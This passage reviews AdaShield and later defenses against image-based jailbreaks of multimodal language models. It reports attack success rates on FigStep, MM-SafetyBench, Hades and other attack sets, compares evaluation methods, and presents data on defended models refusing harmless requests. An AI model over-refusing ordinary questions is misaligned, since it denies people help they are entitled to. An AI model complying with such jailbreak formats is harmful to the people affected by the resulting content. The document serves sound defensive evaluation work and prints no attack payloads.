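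Wang and colleagues conclude from the swapped pools that the prompts transfer between models. This holds reasonably well for CogVLM, which kept more than half of its improvement on MM-SafetyBench when it used LLaVA's pool. With CogVLM's pool, LLaVA kept less than a quarter of its improvement on MM-SafetyBench and almost none on FigStep. CogVLM refused every FigStep test query with the fixed prompt, so its FigStep prompts probably needed no refinement during training. LLaVA would then have received prompts close to AdaShield-S, and its ASR of 25.43% was nearly the same as the 26.05% it had with AdaShield-S. A developer protecting a weaker model would do better to build a new pool for it.

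### Topics missing from the pool

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a pool would help with topics it did not cover. They built one pool from the six MM-SafetyBench topics they class as hard, one from the seven easy topics (such as malware and fraud), and one from all 13. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, which appear to be for LLaVA because the full pool's overall rate matches LLaVA's main result.

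| Pool built from | Tested on easy topics | Tested on hard topics | Tested on all topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy topics | 12.67 | 27.38 | 19.46 |
| Hard topics | 10.95 | 18.92 | 14.63 |
| All topics | 13.86 | 16.82 | 15.22 |

A pool built only from easy topics let through 27.38% of the attacks on hard topics, compared with 16.82% for the full pool, so including hard topics helped. But the pool built from hard topics did better on easy topics than the easy-topic pool did, and slightly better overall than the full pool. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the quality of the training queries matters. Another explanation may be that prompts refined on hard topics produce more refusals of every kind, since they often tell the model to refuse to give any advice.

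The topics in this test were new to the pool, but the attacks had the same format as the stored queries. Both came from the same benchmark, with similar images and stock sentences, so most of the attacks would have passed the similarity threshold whatever their topic.

### The cost of building and running it

AdaShield needs no fine-tuning and no training of additional models, as Wang and colleagues say. In their conclusion, they shorten this to no "additional modules", which is inaccurate for AdaShield-A because it uses Vicuna and GPT-4 to build the pool, and CLIP for every query afterward. The developer can use these existing models as they are, but still has to run them or pay for them.

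Building the pool also takes many calls to the target model. If each of the 156 MM-SafetyBench training queries led to one prompt, and each prompt was tried on all 76 validation queries, validation alone would take 11,856 calls. Failed attempts and GPT-4's rephrasings would add more. The pool only has to be built once for each target model, but the number of calls matters to the web-service customers Wang and colleagues had in mind, who pay for each call.

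Once the pool exists, AdaShield-A is fast. In tests with LLaVA, Wang and colleagues measured an average of 1.82 seconds per harmless query, only 0.06 seconds more than with no defense and about a second less than with AdaShield-S. Harmful queries took 1.46 seconds, about half a second less than with AdaShield-S. MLLM-Protector, which checks and rewrites responses, took 2.88 seconds for harmless queries and 16.03 for harmful ones.

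### Later methods for choosing the guidance

Zhang and colleagues' EchoSafe uses the same joined CLIP embeddings as AdaShield-A, but its memory starts empty and fills during use. After each response, the target model writes a short safety lesson from the exchange, and EchoSafe stores it. For a new query, EchoSafe retrieves the lessons from the most similar past queries. The memory also includes lessons from harmless queries, so it can record that a request was acceptable.

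With EchoSafe, LLaVA-NeXT answered 86% to 96% of the harmless rewrites, depending on the topic, and refused 58% to 93% of the harmful originals. With AdaShield, it refused more of the originals, 82% to 99%. Zhang and colleagues started a new memory for each topic in these tests, which made relevant lessons easier to retrieve than they would be with mixed queries.

The SHIELD defense uses a classifier instead of a similarity search. Ren and colleagues have GPT-5-mini or a smaller model assign each query to one or more of 45 categories, one of which is a general safety rule. The rules for each category cover what the target model should and should not do. For hacking, for example, the model may explain good security practice but not provide working exploits. The action is to block the request, redirect it toward something safe, or answer it. If several categories apply, the model follows the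 strictest action.

In principle, this addresses both of AdaShield-A's retrieval errors. A capable classifier could recognize that a numbered list about baking is harmless, and that a harmful request in a new format is still harmful. But the classifier requires an extra model call, which took 2.65 seconds with GPT-5-mini and 1.23 seconds with the smaller model. By comparison, AdaShield-A took 1.82 seconds to produce its whole response to a harmless query, although the hardware and target models differed.

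Ren and colleagues tested SHIELD on samples of 100 queries from each test set, with mixed results. On MM-SafetyBench, it lowered LLaVA-1.6's jailbreak rate from 81% to 48%. On FigStep, it lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate only from 66% to 62% and raised Qwen2-VL's from 66% to 86%. Even a correct classification helps only if the target model follows the resulting instruction. When the classifier labels a request as one to block, a service could avoid this problem by refusing the request without sending it to the target model.

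Ren and colleagues did not compare SHIELD with AdaShield, and they left professional advice and political lobbying out of their tests, though these were among the topics where AdaShield-A was meant to improve the defense. All five of their test sets contain only harmful requests, so how often SHIELD blocks harmless ones is unknown.

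## Testing whether the defense works

Wang and colleagues' keyword score can both miss successful attacks and report false ones. Its list of refusal phrases includes ordinary words such as "avoid", so an answer that told a burglar to avoid the cameras would count as a refusal. An answer that only describes the picture may contain none of the phrases and count as a successful attack.

### How far to trust the score

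Both errors seem to affect the original results. Undefended MiniGPT-v2 had an ASR of 95.71% on FigStep by keywords but only 3.33% according to the GPT judge. Undefended LLaVA had a lower ASR by keywords (70.47%) than according to the judge (87.21%). At least 16.7% of LLaVA's responses therefore contained a refusal phrase but still broke the rules according to the judge.

Guo and colleagues measured how often the two kinds of score agree. They compared keyword matching with Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe, and used a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

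κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of responses on which the two methods agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each method labels 80% of responses as harmful. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them, so an observed agreement of 68% gives a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. Most of the values Guo and colleagues found were close to zero or negative.

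Kappa doesn't show which method is wrong, and some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Guo and colleagues point out that some MM-SafetyBench questions fall outside Llama Guard's categories of harm. They also give two examples that are labeled harmful in the VLGuard data set but pose little actual risk.

Still, they found clear errors in the keyword method. In one test, they gave harmful questions to Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only language model, with and without written descriptions of the accompanying images. The descriptions appeared to raise its ASR on one part of VLGuard from 11.1% to 79.9%. The researchers read the responses and found that the model was often declining in words that weren't on the list. In their experiment with apologies added after the answer, the method made the opposite error, giving an ASR near zero for models that had answered.

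Since AdaShield's prompt dictates an apology, tests that judge the content of the response are better evidence.

### Comparing defenses on the same attacks

The broadest such test is *MMJ-Bench* (2024), by Weng, Xu and colleagues. They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test of refusals, and turned them into several kinds of image attack. Three of these are structure-based: FigStep, the stacked pictures from MM-SafetyBench, and Hades, which combines typed words and a generated image with some altered pixels. They tested the attacks on six open models from the LLaVA, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL families.

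Even judges that read the content can differ by a factor of two. Without a defense, the average ASR on FigStep was 51.7% when GPT-4 judged the answers and 25.1% when HarmBench's own classifier did. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe a picture's harmful content without doing what the request asks, which GPT-4 counts as harmful and the classifier may not. GPT-4 was also given only the answer, so it could not compare it with the request.

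For the defenses, Weng and colleagues report only the classifier's results. The table gives the average ASR in percent.

| Defense | Models tested | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | Hades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 25.1 | 22.2 | 26.4 |
| AdaShield-S | 6 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 7.2 |
| AdaShield-A | 6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| VLGuard fine-tuning | 4 | 8.5 | 7.5 | 2.9 |
| JailGuard | 6 | 12.0 | 11.7 | 16.3 |

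On average, AdaShield-A let through the smallest share of every type of attack. The VLGuard averages cover only four models, but the ranking is the same on those four, where AdaShield-A let through 0.6% of FigStep attacks, 1.7% of MM-SafetyBench attacks and about 1% of Hades attacks. Nearly all of VLGuard's failures came from Qwen-VL, which still answered 33% of FigStep attacks after fine-tuning. VLGuard stopped every attack on the two LLaVA models. On these figures, developers have a strong reason to prefer AdaShield if they run Qwen-VL, but little reason if they can fine-tune LLaVA.

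The fixed prompt was almost as good as the pool on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. It did worse on Hades, and on Qwen-VL it raised the attack success rate from 11% to 16%.

Some of the models were hard to attack because they didn't understand the task. InstructBLIP often repeated the text in a FigStep picture. MiniGPT-4 took the instruction as a request to draw something and apologized for being unable to, which a keyword program would score as a refusal. These models' low attack success rates are weak evidence of safety, but they lower the average for every defense.

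AdaShield-A's pools probably also contained attacks in the FigStep and MM-SafetyBench formats. Its rates are all multiples of about 1/175, while those for AdaShield-S are multiples of 1/200. This suggests that Weng and colleagues used 25 of the 200 requests to build each pool and tested on the rest. If so, they tested AdaShield-A on new harmful requests in a format its pool already contained, as in the original tests.

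JailGuard, the weakest defense in the table, sends the model several rotated copies of the image and treats inconsistent answers as a sign of an attack. This works only if the model refuses some of the copies, so it helps least with models that rarely refuse.

Weng and colleagues tested another detector, CIDER, which removes noise from the image and measures how much the image's similarity to the typed query changes. A large change suggests that someone has optimized the pixels to carry harmful meaning. A FigStep picture has no hidden noise to remove, so they ran CIDER only on perturbation-based attacks, where it reduced the average ASR to between 2.7% and 12.0%. They ran AdaShield only on a different group, the three attacks in the table, so the results don't show which of the two defenses is better. VLGuard was the only defense that did well on both groups, with an average ASR of at most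 3.6% on the perturbation-based attacks.

### What AdaShield-A cost on ordinary questions

Weng and colleagues also ran MM-Vet and concluded that AdaShield-A had a minimal or positive effect. That is fair for five of the six models, but LLaVA-1.5 lost half its score.

| Model | No defense | AdaShield-A | VLGuard | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.306 | 0.152 | 0.307 | 0.191 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.305 | 0.372 | 0.333 | 0.262 |
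| Qwen-VL | 0.492 | 0.495 | 0.504 | 0.292 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.261 | 0.299 | not tested | 0.127 |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 0.227 | 0.203 | 0.202 | 0.130 |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 0.197 | 0.247 | not tested | 0.161 |

The loss is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' result for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, which lost almost nothing with AdaShield-A. The gains are odd too, because if AdaShield-A adds no prompt to an ordinary question, the model receives the same input as before and its score should stay the same. Either the similarity threshold allowed AdaShield-A to add prompts to many ordinary questions, or the scores vary considerably between runs. Such variation could perhaps explain a gain of 0.05, but is unlikely to explain the loss of half a score. Weng and colleagues don't discuss the LLaVA-1.5 result, and they give no MM-Vet scores for AdaShield-S.

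### Refusals of harmless requests

MM-Vet scores don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers, so Guo and colleagues counted refusals directly. With AdaShield-S, several models often refused requests to describe harmless photographs. The researchers also found many refusals on MM-SafetyBench questions from which the harmful content had been removed, some of which came with a blank image. Some of these questions make no sense without the original picture, so the researchers looked mainly at how much refusals increased. They put the defense prompt after the question for every model, which may not match how Wang and colleagues used it. VLGuard also caused excessive refusals in both tests.

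Yang and colleagues report results for newer models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows, in percent, the ASR with no defense and with AdaShield, and the share of harmless MM-Vet questions the models refused with AdaShield.

| Model | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | SPA-VL | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.4 → 2.4 | 38.6 → 8.6 | 45.3 → 32.5 | 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6 → 3.2 | 42.3 → 10.5 | 48.5 → 35.3 | 26.2 |
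| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 42.6 → 5.6 | 48.6 → 14.3 | 54.3 → 38.5 | 30.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78.4 → 12.4 | 62.3 → 22.6 | 65.5 → 45.3 | 29.4 |

AdaShield was the best defense against FigStep on three of the four models, and VLGuard was better on the fourth, LLaVA-1.5. On SPA-VL, AdaShield was the worst of the three defenses on every model. Yang and colleagues explain that the harm in SPA-VL lies in the relation between the question and the picture, so a search for harmful words or objects finds little. AdaShield-S prompts the model to consider the image and instruction together, but this evidently isn't enough.

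AdaShield's refusal rates are two to three times those of VLGuard, which were 9% to 13%. Yang and colleagues' own method, which fine-tunes a model on neutral questions about threatening pictures, had rates of 2% to 3%. Yang and colleagues did not report how often the undefended models refused, so AdaShield may not have caused all of its refusals, though refusals are rare on MM-Vet without a defense.

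They also don't say which version of AdaShield they ran, but the results are most likely for AdaShield-S, which uses a fixed prompt. They call the defense "adaptive" in one place, but elsewhere they refer to its "static prompt", and the words they quote from that prompt match AdaShield-S. The refusal rates also suggest AdaShield-S, because AdaShield-A should have added nothing to most MM-Vet questions.

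Yang and colleagues also scored the quality of responses, based on politeness, helpfulness, completeness, logic and information. AdaShield scored between 0.02 and 0.06, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for their own method. A bare apology will score badly on this scale. That matters when a question about medicines is misread as harmful, because the user would want an explanation, but someone seeking malware is owed none.

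AdaShield and the rival had similar average attack success rates across the three attack sets on Qwen3-VL-8B, at 14.5% and 14.2% respectively. The rival's main advantage is therefore its handling of harmless questions, but using it requires access to the model's weights.

### Models that reason before they answer

Developers now train many models to write out a chain of reasoning before the final answer. This reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when the answer is a refusal, so a jailbreak can succeed there too. In *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026), Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues tested the AdaShield-S prompt on six open multimodal reasoning models. The table gives the ASR on Hades in percent.

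| Model | No defense | AdaShield-S | SafeThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 69.1 | 43.8 | 5.7 |
| OpenVLThinker | 66.7 | 21.1 | 2.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 28.7 | 12.9 | 2.2 |
| Vision-R1 | 62.0 | 21.9 | 8.4 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 6.0 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 26.9 | 10.9 | 2.0 |

SafeThink is the researchers' own method. A separate safety model scores each reasoning step, and when a step looks unsafe, SafeThink inserts the phrase "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. The researchers chose that phrase using 500 examples from the same four benchmarks they used for testing, an advantage the AdaShield prompt did not have.

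AdaShield-S prevented 37% to 68% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. On five of the six models, it beat the three other existing defenses in the test, which shorten the model's reasoning or begin it with a sentence about safety. But attacks still succeeded far more often than the 7.2% that Weng and colleagues found for the same prompt on Hades.

Much of that difference may come from the scoring. Ghosal and colleagues sampled three responses to each query and counted the attack as successful if GPT-4 found harm in any of them, including in the reasoning. If the three responses were independent, R1-Onevision's 43.8% would imply a single-response rate of about 17%, since 1 − (1 − 0.17)³ is about 0.43. Responses to the same query tend to be similar, so the true single-response rate is probably higher. The stricter count is reasonable for a public service, where a user can ask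 again.

AdaShield usually works best against FigStep, but on one model, LlamaV-o1, it lowered FigStep's attack success rate only from 60.2% to 38.4%. On JailbreakV-28K, a dataset that puts the jailbreak in the typed text, more than half of the attacks on LlamaV-o1 still succeeded with AdaShield.

A fixed prompt acts once, before the model starts reasoning. Ghosal and colleagues argue that the first few reasoning steps determine whether the model will comply, and that correcting the model at that stage works better than putting a warning in the input. Their results support this, although their method, SafeThink, also benefits from a second model that checks the text.

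### Requests that are dangerous only in context

All the attacks above contain a harmful request. In other cases, the question and the picture are each harmless, but combining them creates a danger. For example, a user might ask how to practice a golf swing, which is safe on a lawn but not in a crowded office. The test set MSSBench pairs the same question with a safe and an unsafe scene, and a model should help in the first case and warn or refuse in the second. MOSSBench tests the reverse problem, using harmless requests that look alarming.

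In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues used both sets to compare a version of AdaShield they call AdaShield-Adapt with their own method, SafeCoDe. SafeCoDe uses a second model to judge whether the scene is safe, then raises or lowers the probability that the answer begins with a refusal. The table gives percentages for the conversational part of MSSBench and for MOSSBench.

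| Model | Defense | Unsafe scenes handled correctly | Safe scenes handled correctly | Average | MOSSBench refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | None | 2.5 | 99.5 | 51.0 | 7.3 |
| | AdaShield-Adapt | 16.2 | 85.8 | 51.0 | 27.0 |
| | SafeCoDe | 30.1 | 97.3 | 63.7 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 12.8 | 95.3 | 54.0 | 23.7 |
| | AdaShield-Adapt | 31.8 | 81.7 | 56.8 | 37.0 |
| | SafeCoDe | 37.0 | 94.0 | 65.5 | 6.3 |

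A model that always helped or always refused would average 50% on MSSBench. AdaShield-Adapt left LLaVA's average unchanged at 51.0%. Refusals rose by the same amount in unsafe and safe scenes, so the model got no better at telling them apart. With Qwen3-VL, the defense raised the average by less than 3 points.

The effect was stronger in the part of MSSBench where the model decides what a household robot or similar assistant should do. Qwen3-VL's accuracy on unsafe scenes rose from 11.1% to 84.4%, but on safe scenes it fell from 94.4% to 28.9%. A robot that declines most ordinary jobs would be impractical to use.

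These figures may not apply to the original AdaShield-A. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe AdaShield-Adapt as choosing between strict and relaxed prompts according to the estimated risk, whereas AdaShield-A adds no prompt to a query that resembles no stored attack. Most MSSBench questions look nothing like FigStep, so AdaShield-A might have added no prompt to them. It would then have caused fewer refusals but given almost no protection.

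Even SafeCoDe handled only 37% of the unsafe conversational scenes correctly on Qwen3-VL, so the problem is hard for every method in the comparison. SafeCoDe also needs the model's token probabilities, which customers of a web service may not have.

### Attacks outside the design

Wang and colleagues designed AdaShield for structure-based attacks and excluded perturbation-based attacks from its scope. The defense has this limit because its prompt tells the model to look for suspicious text or objects, and a picture of a panda altered by a perturbation-based attack contains neither. The prompt might still help the model notice a harmful request in the typed text, but Weng and colleagues did not test this.

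Some Hades pictures have altered pixels as well as readable words. With AdaShield-S, R1-Onevision's ASR was about 45% on the Hades pictures with typed words, whether or not they also had altered pixels. This is only weak evidence about attacks that depend on altered pixels, because the alterations made almost no difference without a defense either.

These tests also used existing attacks, and an attacker who knows about a defense and adapts to it may succeed more often than those attacks did.

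### A checklist for judging a defense prompt

Someone deciding whether to use AdaShield, or a similar defense, could check four things:

1. Score the responses with both a keyword program and a model that reads the request and the answer. Then read a sample of the cases where the two disagree.
2. Include harmless inputs that look like attacks, such as a numbered list about baking in the FigStep format, and count refusals with and without the defense. Everyday questions are too easy.
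3. Leave at least one whole attack format out of the pool and test on it. New topics in a familiar format do not show what happens when retrieval finds no match.
4. Run all of this on the exact model that users will reach, with its reasoning switched on if it has any. LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 come from the same family, and AdaShield-A halved the MM-Vet score of one and raised that of the other.
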